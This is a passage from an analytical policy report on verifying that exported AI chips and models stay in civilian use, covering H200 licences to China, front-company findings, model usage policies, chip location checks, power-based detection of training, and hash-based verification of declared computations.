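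Even a prompt, cooperative visit would mainly show that the chips had not moved, which a remote location check could show more cheaply. Inspectors might find evidence of a forbidden workload in customer records or logs. But China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, so even a buyer that had followed the conditions might have to refuse to share those records.

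### Using chips without buying them

A military user can also use chips remotely, without moving them across a border. A Chinese laboratory, for example, can open an account with a cloud company in Malaysia and run its jobs on chips there over the internet. American export law developed around goods, software and technical information that cross borders, and for years BIS held that renting out computing power was a service, not an export.

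In May 2025, BIS narrowed this gap with guidance warning that a cloud company may need a licence if it knows that a customer from China or certain other countries will use the chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the government control remote access much as it controls exports. The H200 rule, published the same week, sets its own remote-access conditions for licensed chips in China.

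These measures still depend heavily on what the cloud company knows. A seller of physical chips has a delivery address, but a cloud company may have only a customer's company name, email address and means of payment. A military laboratory could rent through a company with no visible connection to it. The January rule makes the company that bought the chips responsible for noticing this, although that company would lose revenue by turning the customer away and might face trouble at home for reporting its own country's army to Washington.

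### Many approvals, few early deliveries

For months there were almost no chips to inspect. On 24 February David Peters, the official in charge of export enforcement, told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By mid-May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had arrived (The Next Web, *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*).

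The main obstacle was the Chinese government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was blocking purchases to protect its own chip industry and avoid dependence on the United States, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. China also distrusts the hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in an earlier chip, the H20, and Nvidia denied there were any. Both governments were therefore asking for assurances about what the other might do with the same chips.

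In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Four months later the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, issued between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they show how much the government was willing to allow rather than how much China received.

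That may have changed quickly. In early November, Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong. If that figure is right, far more chips had moved by then than when Kessler testified, though the chips in Hong Kong may not yet be in use.

Because so little has been delivered, the absence of proven violations is weak evidence that buyers keep their promises. Most of the evidence so far concerns whether the government knew whom it was licensing.

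### The companies with empty offices

One of the approved companies, New Matrix, had Commerce Department clearance to assemble H200s into servers. It was 17 months old when New York Times reporters went to find it in November. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a Turkish translation of their report, describes a bare grey shell in an industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, with wires hanging where the lights should have been. The building's directory did not list the company. A summary by Times of AI adds that staff at the property management office had no record of it either.

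Chinese corporate records connect two of New Matrix's main owners to companies associated with Wise Road, a private equity firm that the United States put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for firms linked to Wise Road. New Matrix did not respond. In September the newspaper had found an apparently unused office at the address of another approved company, Maginfra, which analysts link to the blacklisted server maker Inspur. It also reported that some other approved companies had ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers.

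Reporters found the empty office and the ownership records. The analysts infer that New Matrix is a front, but no government body has publicly agreed. The reports do not show that either company delivered an H200 to the Chinese armed forces.

An empty office is also only moderate evidence of a front, because young companies sometimes register at one address and work at another. The ownership links are more worrying because an honest server assembler is less likely to have them, but they concern who controls the company, not what its customers would compute. Still, the licence depends on BIS knowing who receives the chips, and a check before approval could have found these problems the way reporters did, by visiting the address and reading corporate records. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing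 enough to ensure that buyers followed the terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

BIS replied that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. It cited $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and more than 90 enforcement officers hired in 2026. Those figures show more enforcement overall, but not how New Matrix passed the agency's review.

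Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, answered that it would make no sense for China's armed forces to rely on American chips, and that Beijing was tightly restricting H200 imports to favour domestic suppliers, according to Times of AI. The second point agrees with what American officials had said. The first is a reasonable argument about incentives, because Washington could cut off supplies in a crisis, but past purchases count against it. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified 97 different AI chips in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020, nearly all of them designed by American companies.

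### Pressure to approve

Officials can also approve a sale despite knowing about a risk. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. According to Stanciuc's (2026) summary in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections.

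The accounts are anonymous, and a senior official may have good reasons to hurry a slow office or overrule another department. Outsiders cannot tell whether the decisions were wrong without knowing what the other agencies objected to. But nearly all the scrutiny in this system happens before shipment. If staff had less time to investigate a buyer and missed something, no later inspection was required that might have caught it.

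### What Nvidia's lawyer told Congress

On 2 December members of two House committees questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, under oath for more than nine hours. This was a closed-door interview, though news reports sometimes call it a hearing, and most of what the public knows about it comes from politicians who were in the room. The fullest account, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), is the Republican majority's selection of his answers.

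According to that summary, Kessler sent Teter draft national security conditions for H200 sales in early 2026. Teter shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, collected their edits, and joined a call between government agencies to explain the companies' position. The companies were thus commenting on safeguards against their own possible misconduct, although regulators often consult an industry about draft rules, and a condition that no buyer could carry out would be useless. The summary doesn't include the edits, so it doesn't show whether they weakened the conditions.

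The committee calls these firms "Chinese military companies" in its headline. Tencent has been on the Pentagon's list of such companies since January 2025, which Tencent calls a mistake. The Commerce Department still cleared Tencent to buy H200s, because being on that list does not by itself make a company a military end user under export law. One American department can therefore regard a company as military while another, also following its own rules, licenses it for civilian use.

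Teter also confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use Maginfra and New Matrix as intermediaries. This makes it less likely that the two firms were pure inventions, since established customers wanted to work with them, but it does not show who controls them. The committee says that when members asked about reports that the firms might be smuggling fronts, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. It matters under the H200 licence, which allows the chip into China but, through its civilian-use condition, forbids diversion to certain users there. His doubt would be reasonable under a ban on all sales to China, which the chip's arrival would already violate.

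Members from both parties concluded that Nvidia had been careless. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, said the company "had no real person in charge" of export compliance. Chief executive Jensen Huang had named Teter as that person the day before, but Teter said he was not really in charge. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman, thought Nvidia still had the compliance controls of a video game chip maker, according to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). Lawmakers disagreed about how candid Teter was. Several members praised him as more candid than Huang, and PBS News' *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Jensen Huang testimony in widening inquiry* (2026) quoted praise of him as "forthright". In *Moolenaar* (2026), a statement from the House Select Committee on China, chairman John Moolenaar complained that Teter could not give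 straight answers about compliance.

Nvidia says it did screen customers. Teter testified that Nvidia had refused requests to join military-related projects and kept an internal list of customers to whom it would not sell, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia General Counsel Says Chipmaker Refused Military-Project Requests* (2026). Huang told Congress that he believed the company had complied with export controls. He admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said Nvidia had not known, as Gioino reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026).

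Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that American officials were investigating over suspected diversion to China. That case is separate from the H200 licences, but it shows what private screening can miss. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in October 2025 without informing the US authorities, according to EconoTimes. Teter also indicated that Nvidia might not have told server manufacturers that use its chips about later blocks on companies in the same network, so those manufacturers could have kept selling to them. He said that in 2025, if as many as 50 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could not be located, he might not have treated that as a sign of smuggling. A gap of that size could be a clerical error or one of many small smuggled shipments, and the government cannot see a pattern if the company never reports such gaps.

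### The European Union's military exclusion

Under American export law, a company benefits from calling a use civilian. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead gives companies and agencies that want to avoid its duties a reason to call a system military. The Act regulates AI systems sold or used in the EU but exempts those used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them.

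The word "exclusively" limits this exemption. According to the Act's preamble, the result depends on how the use changes:

- If someone uses a military system for a civilian, humanitarian or policing purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use, and the user has to make sure the system complies.
- If a company sells one system for both military and civilian purposes, the Act applies to the system, and the company has to comply.
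- If an army takes a system sold for civilian purposes and uses it for defence, that military use is outside the Act.

If an army buys a face-recognition system to guard its bases, the Act does not apply. If the army then lends the system to the police to scan the crowd outside a football stadium, the exemption ends, and the police are subject to the Act's ban on live face recognition in public places, which has only narrow exceptions. Once the police return the system, military use is exempt again.

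This is a sensible way to handle changes of purpose, because whether the law applies depends on how a system is used, not on a permanent label. It also avoids inspections of military computers, which EU governments would not have accepted. But civilian regulators will often be unable to tell when a system's use changes, because they would need to observe the uses that the Act excludes. The Act also has no procedure for testing a claim of exclusive military use in advance. A regulator may need a whistleblower, a leaked contract or a court case to challenge an interior ministry's claim that it uses a system only for national security.

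The exclusion does not protect foreign governments from military AI and was not designed to. An EU company can supply a targeting system to an army without promising anything under the Act about how the army will use it. Other laws, including arms export controls and the law of armed conflict, may still apply.

### Terms of use for models

Model developers add their own civilian-use conditions through licences and usage policies. How well they can enforce these conditions depends on how they release the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see which account sent a request, refuse the request and close the account. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can run the model privately, and the developer may never learn of a breach.

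The Chinese case involves Llama, whose weights Meta publishes. Meta's usage policy prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 military dialogue records to build ChatBIT, which was meant to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta called the use unauthorised and said that one outdated American model hardly mattered compared with China's own investment in AI.

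This is good evidence that military researchers adapted a general-purpose model in breach of its terms, but it does not show that Chinese forces ever used ChatBIT in operations. The breach became known because the researchers published their work, and Meta had no technical means of finding a similar project that stayed secret. Days later Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and contractors use Llama. Its policy then restricted which militaries could use the model instead of barring all military use.

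Chinese developers have also changed their terms. DeepSeek's early model licence prohibited military use "in any way". In January 2025 the company released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no such restriction. The following month the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that, according to Reuters, ran on DeepSeek and could drive itself in combat-support missions.

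American companies moved in the same direction. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it gave Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts with the same ceiling.

The best-documented American case is Anthropic's Claude, which the US military reportedly used in its strikes on Iran. Anthropic had agreed to military work but kept its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company accept every lawful use. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged Hegseth's declaration in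 court.

The Pentagon objected openly to Anthropic's terms and used its power as a customer and a government to try to change them, whereas a smuggler would have to hide a forbidden use. Anthropic could refuse to change the terms, but it may see little of what users ask the model to do on a classified network. A foreign government would be in an even weaker position, because it is not a party to the contract, cannot enforce the limits, and may not learn of it if the company and the Pentagon agree to drop them.

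## Locating AI chips and measuring their work from outside

The American licences for H200 chips restrict who may use them but do not require anyone to look for the chips after delivery. Governments could fill part of this gap by tracking chips from the factory, checking their location over the internet, photographing large sites from space and sending inspectors. Once they have found a site, they could measure its electricity use or read the chips' sensors to learn what kind of work the chips are doing.

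### Following chips from the factory

A chip registry records who owns each AI chip and where it is. The manufacturer would enter a chip's serial number when the chip leaves the factory, and each later owner would report a sale or a move. This is feasible because few companies are involved. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to enforce international AI agreements, points out that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC dominates the packaging step that joins this memory to the processor. An inspector could compare these firms' sales with the number of chips a designer says it has made.

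The next step is to compare sales with declarations. Suppose Nvidia's records show that a company bought 100,000 chips, and the company declares two data centers that hold 60,000 and 38,000. The other 2,000 could be spares, broken chips awaiting disposal or part of a hidden cluster. Inspectors cannot tell which from the registry, but they can ask the company to account for those 2,000 chips.

Using public information, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But a cloud company may own dozens of data centers, so knowing who owns a chip does not show which building it is in. The sites Epoch has located hold only about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the total. A government could locate more, because Epoch looked only for very large sites and relied on public sources.

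Cloud companies' billing records would also help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates them as usable today because providers already log the type of chip, the hours used and the network traffic. But each provider's records cover only its own customers, and a company or army that runs its own chips produces no billing records.

### Checking location by signal delay

A chip can also help prove where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message over the internet, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the exchange takes 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 500 kilometres of the server.

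Suppose an exporter sells a chip for use in Singapore and a smuggler takes it to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. A signal from a server in Singapore would need at least 45 milliseconds for the round trip, and the chip could not shorten that time. A slow reply is weaker evidence than a fast one, because a congested network would also delay the signal. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

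The method depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies this as the main weakness, because anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Protecting the key against a government with a good laboratory is much harder than protecting it against a smuggler.

Inspectors don't depend on the key. They can count the chips in a declared building and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could start without new technology, but they need the owner's permission to enter. A remote check, by contrast, can reveal a chip's general area but little else about the site. Remote checks could run continuously, with inspectors visiting when a chip stops replying.

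Neither approach can show who is using a chip. A location check is most useful where the rule is about location, such as a ban on a certain chip in China. If Nvidia has a licence to sell an H200 to a company in Beijing, a reply from within 500 kilometres of the city would fit the licence. But the reply would look the same if the army were using the chip, in a building across town or through a cloud account.

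### American legislation and Nvidia's software

By early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported chips but had not yet done so. Members of both chambers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Senate version would require exported chips to have location checks within 180 days and any chip found outside its licensed location to be reported, according to a summary titled *Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

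The committee's version is weaker. It gives the Commerce Department a year instead of 180 days and no longer requires electronic location checks. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), inspections or company attestations would also be acceptable. An attestation is a signed statement that the chips are where they should be, so if the department chose that option, it would be using one declaration to support another.

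The inspections also have a weakness. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the blogger Laiba Rehman, who says she has no legal training, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits and does not require them to be unannounced. An owner who knew the date could move chips in or out beforehand. The Commerce Department could fix this when it writes the detailed rules.

The industry disagrees about whether electronic checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account, so the claim rests on one supporter's recollection. It is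 plausible because measuring a delay is simple, but nobody has tested whether the check can be made hard to cheat on millions of chips.

In December 2025, Nvidia said it was introducing a similar tool for data center operators. The monitoring software can estimate a chip's location from the delay in its messages to Nvidia's servers. It could help an honest company keep track of its chips, but installation is voluntary, so a smuggler would not install it.

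Support in Congress grew in the autumn. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said on 12 November there was a growing consensus for limits on chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction in US Congress* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval the sponsors needed. The Chip Security Act had been one of the three candidates since July, according to Senator Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Congress still had to publish the final text and vote on it.

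The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location checks would let the United States sell more chips abroad, because officials would no longer have to choose between broad bans and widespread smuggling. This is a good argument about smuggling, but it does not apply to a licensed buyer who keeps the chips at the right address and rents them to an army.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

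Registries and location checks cover only chips that somebody has already recorded. To find the rest, a government has to look for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten measure the size of a site by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The table shows how visible features disappear as sites get smaller.

| Size in H100 chips | Power | Cooling equipment | What it resembles from above |
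|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very few buildings of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A 12-metre shipping container |

Cooling is the main clue because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 100 chips needs only the kind of air conditioning that 43 percent of American commercial buildings have.

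A program that looks for data centers in satellite images gave a similar result in one test. It recognised every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Four sites are too few to establish the detection limit precisely, and intelligence agencies have better images and more analysts than the researcher who built the program.

In electricity records, steady use day and night distinguishes a data center from an office, but not from a paper mill, smelter or cryptocurrency mine. Probably between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, few enough for an agency to examine one by one. Above 0.1 megawatts there are 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of other businesses use about as much power. A foreign government would also need the local electricity company to hand over its records.

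These figures assume that the owner is not trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a secret site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although they think the larger one would be hard to conceal. They suggest that sales records set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, since it cannot contain more chips than are missing. They estimate that about a million chips remain unaccounted for after allowing for those a determined investigator could trace, so the limit is too high to be reassuring.

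Scattered sites make the search harder still. A site with 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would need about 19 months to perform as many operations as OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-4. Ten such sites could in principle do it in two months if they worked together over fast enough links, and each would look like a hospital from above. This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of relying on searching for secret data centers.

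Some military work needs far less. The Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 dialogue records. If each record had about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives:

6 × 13 billion × 100 million ≈ 8 × 10¹⁸ operations

A single server with eight H100s, again running at 40 percent of top speed, could do this in about 40 minutes. Satellites would not find that server, and even a complete registry would list it among thousands of similar ones.

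### How training shows up in electricity use

Once a Verifier knows where the chips are, it can try to learn what they are doing. Inference only runs data forward through the model. In training, the chips also work backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error before adjusting it. The backward calculation takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

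In a large cluster, the chips must also exchange results before starting the next step. Their power use is high while they calculate and falls while they communicate, and this cycle repeats about once a second. Inference is less regular, because requests arrive unpredictably and the software keeps regrouping them. Three studies in 2026 tested how well these differences reveal the type of work when measurements are taken at increasing distances from the chip's circuits or in less detail.

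The closest measurement comes from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026). The researchers clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip trained or ran 17 openly available language models or did 25 other things, including sitting idle. A program then sorted the traces in two stages, first separating AI from other work and then training from inference.

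The classifier put 97 percent of the traces in the right class, even though the researchers tested it on models they had not used to build it. More than half of the traces were of training, so a program could have scored fairly well by favouring that class. The researchers therefore also calculated an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and counted the three classes equally. The result was 0.955 out of 1. The step that adjusts the model's weights was the most recognisable part of training, because the chip then spends most of its time moving data to and from memory and uses less power.

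The probe belongs to the Verifier, so the owner's software cannot falsify its readings. But somebody has to install and guard a probe on each chip, and the researchers tested only one chip. The readings may also reveal too much. Other researchers have used similar signals to recover a model's design and even its weights, the kind of secrets that make owners refuse inspections. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their method worked nearly as well with 256 times fewer readings, so a slower probe might reduce this risk.

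Reading the chip's own sensors is cheaper. Nvidia chips already report their temperature, power draw, memory use and other measurements, known as telemetry. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of these readings once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop's graphics card to the B200 used in data centers. They made 1,404 runs, covering 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 others, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, although a table in the paper lists only 16 in the last group.

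The program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It found 98.9 percent of the training but wrongly labelled 3.06 percent of the other work as training. On types of chip it had not seen, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate when the work was undisguised.

That error rate matters more at a real site than in the experiment, where well over half of the runs were training. Suppose that only 1 percent of the work at an inference center is secret training. By Bayes' rule, a positive result multiplies the odds of training by 0.989 / 0.0306, or about 32. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 3, so three out of four positive results would still be false. Because the program gives a probability, a Verifier could set a stricter threshold to reduce false positives, but would then miss more of the training.

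A bigger weakness is that the owner's software normally reports these readings. An owner who controlled that software could send the Verifier old readings from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering and signs them on their way to the Verifier. They leave building that protection to engineers.

### Metering a whole site

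A power meter on a building's supply cable would remove the need to put a probe on every chip or to trust the chips. Its readings are harder to interpret, because they combine the power of thousands of chips and are taken far less often. Operators keep such measurements secret, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested the idea on simulated data.

In their simulation, one main job uses 90 percent of the power for AI work. It is either inference, as the owner has declared, or a secret training run. Several smaller training and fine-tuning jobs use the rest. The researchers' program searches five minutes of readings for a rhythm of about one cycle a second. This rhythm speeds up and slows down, for example when one overheated chip holds up all the others, so the program follows it as it changes; a search for a single fixed frequency would lose it.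 The program uses a method from passive sonar, which listens for sounds under water. Physicists later adopted the same method to search for gravitational waves.

When no one tried to hide the training, the program detected at least 96 percent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It detected all of them when the rhythm was fairly stable. The meter needs only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second would blur the rhythm and reduce detection to about a third.

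Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of their simulation on published measurements, but they designed the inference part themselves and have not compared it with a real site. Ansari noted in April that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues have since provided some, and the next step is to test them at a working data center.

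All three studies also tested disguised training. Disguise made some training considerably harder to detect, particularly when that kind of disguise was new to the detector, but it usually made training slower or less efficient. On the single H200, for example, it reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. In the site simulation, the most successful disguise still failed within a day in 87 percent of runs, and it nearly doubled the computing needed to train a small model. An owner with plenty of spare chips might accept that inefficiency. The results also cover only the disguises these researchers thought of.

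### What a 1 percent false-alarm rate means

The 1 percent in the power-meter study applies to each five-minute observation. There are 288 of these in a day, so an honest site that ran only its declared work would produce:

288 × 0.01 = 2.88 false alarms a day

If the errors were independent, the chance of an error-free day would be 0.99 to the power 288, or about 6 percent. A Verifier watching 100 honest sites would receive an average of 288 false alarms a day, far more than inspectors could follow up.

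Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by combining the observations. For each one, they calculate *p*, the share of harmless observations that would look at least as suspicious, and turn it into a score:

score = 1 / (2√*p*)

An observation that would be among the most suspicious 1 percent at an honest site scores 5, while an ordinary one, with *p* at 0.5, scores about 0.7. The program multiplies the scores together as the day goes on and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five observations in a row with a score of 5 would raise the alarm, since they multiply to 3,125, but one odd observation among many ordinary ones would not.

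The researchers designed this test to have a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent over the whole observation period. In 2,000 simulated days without a secret training run, it raised three false alarms, or 0.15 percent. At that rate, a Verifier watching 1,000 honest sites for a day would expect one or two false alarms.

The guarantee assumes that false alarms are independent, but in a real building they may not be. Some harmless jobs and some inference jobs that process large batches of text repeat the same calculation about once a second. The researchers also found that the power controls of a real chip could produce a slow rhythm of their own. Such equipment or work would repeatedly look suspicious, and multiplying the scores would make the Verifier more confident in a wrong answer. To prevent this, the Verifier would first have to measure each site while it knew that no secret training was going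 on, which takes time and the owner's cooperation.

### No class for civilian or military work

A reliable meter could expose some false declarations. If an owner says that a site only answers customers' questions, but the meter indicates a large training run, either the declaration is wrong or something else at the site produces the same pattern. Inspectors would have good reason to ask for an explanation, as they did when they saw how much electricity the supposed transformer factory at Tarmiya used.

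The finding would not show that the training was military, because none of the three methods distinguishes civilian from military work. Gargiulo and Kulp's program classifies work as training, inference or non-AI. Rahman and Tajdari's separates training from everything else, and the power meter is used to detect a training run where the owner has declared inference.

Training, inference and non-AI work each include both civilian and military or intelligence uses. A company might train a speech-recognition model to transcribe calls to an insurance office, and an intelligence agency might train one to transcribe intercepted phone calls. If both use the same design, the same chips and the same amount of audio, their chips will perform the same kinds of calculation in the same order. The words in the recordings have no known effect on power use that would let someone reading a meter tell the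 two apart. Inference includes both a bank's chatbot and a program that picks out targets, and non-AI work includes both weather forecasts and simulations of a missile in flight.

Researchers could try to add a military class by collecting power traces from military jobs. But the program might score well on that sample only because the armed forces in it used smaller models or older chips. It would then fail as soon as an army trained a model the same size as a commercial one, or used the commercial one itself.

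## Checking declared computations without exposing secrets

Reading a site's code, data and model outputs could often reveal what a power meter cannot, but those files also contain the secrets that make owners refuse inspections. Researchers are therefore designing systems in which computers check the files and report to the Verifier only whether the files match the owner's declaration and comply with an agreed rule.

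### Four goals and six layers

Baker and colleagues turn the four ways a Prover can cheat into four goals for the Verifier:

1. Confirm that the declared models and outputs came from the declared computations.
2. Confirm that the declared models, data and code comply with the rule.
3. Confirm that known sites are not doing large amounts of undeclared work.
4. Confirm that nobody has a large hidden site, or a large hidden collection of chips spread over small ones.

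Some claims require only some of these goals. A company needs only the first to show that its chips produced last week's weather forecast. It needs the first three to show that the chips did nothing except permitted work, and a government making the same claim for a whole country needs all four. The claim that a site is civilian is one of the harder ones to verify because it rules out all other uses.

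Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Each layer could in principle meet all four goals, so the others would still work if one failed. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps that copy the data passing between machines, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

In the sensor layer, the Verifier repeats random parts of the declared jobs on separate computers to confirm that they took place. It also uses the sensors to check that the declared jobs account for nearly all of the chips' work. An owner could try to hide a secret job by claiming that a declared one ran slowly, so the Verifier has to estimate how fast each job should run. Baker and colleagues list this estimate among the unsolved research problems.

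### Security features inside the chip

Some of the necessary features already exist. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. Attestation lets a chip prove to outsiders that it is, for example, a genuine Nvidia chip with the latest security updates, as the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains.

Confidential computing builds on both. Several parties send encrypted data to a protected area of a chip, where only a program they have all approved can decrypt it. The chip runs the program and signs the result. A developer could supply a model and a government could supply secret test questions, and both would learn the score without seeing the other's input. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined.

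A Verifier would need the chips to issue a signed certificate for every job, not just run occasional tests. Each certificate would link a model to the data and code that produced it, and the chips' owner must not be able to delete any of the certificates. An open-source program already produces a limited version of them. If the full version worked, it would show more precisely what the chips had done than any outside measurement could.

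The owner has the chips and could attack their security features in private for years. Such features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Manufacturers can repair some flaws with new software, but a hardware flaw usually stays until someone replaces the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. For this reason, much of the recent work uses separate devices that inspectors could add to existing data centers.

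### One job from start to finish

These devices depend on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file or a stretch of network traffic. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly calculate the input from the hash or find a second input that produces it. A Prover that hands over the hash of a record today therefore reveals almost nothing about the record, but cannot pass off a different record as the original next month.

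Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), traces one request through such a system. Suppose a customer asks a model to summarise a contract:

1. The request enters a group of servers through a network link, and the answer leaves by the same link. A tap on the link copies everything that passes.
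2. The tap calculates a hash for each batch of traffic. The Verifier and the Prover both store the hashes, but only the Prover keeps the traffic itself.
3. The Prover writes a manifest, which records which hashes belong to which job and which model and settings the job used.
4. Later, the Verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The Prover has to deliver the matching traffic, with the information needed to repeat the job, to an isolated group of computers inside its own data center.
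5. These computers hash the traffic again and compare the result with the stored hashes. They then repeat the calculation, check that it gives the recorded answer, and test the job against the agreed rule.
6. If the job passes, only that result leaves. If it fails, the computers may also identify the hashes of the suspicious traffic.

The Verifier can check a declared computation by repeating part of it, which is called re-execution, without ever seeing the contract. The Verifier can do this at any time after the job, as long as the Prover has kept the records.

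The isolated computers need to satisfy both sides. Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters with different hardware and software, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and nothing leaves unless their results agree.

Even these clusters may have to use AI chips that nobody fully trusts, because only such chips are fast enough. Cankaya proposes giving the fast chip the inputs but not the answer the Prover declared. A small, simple computer then compares the chip's answer with the declared one. A rigged chip could not copy the declared answer because it would never receive it.

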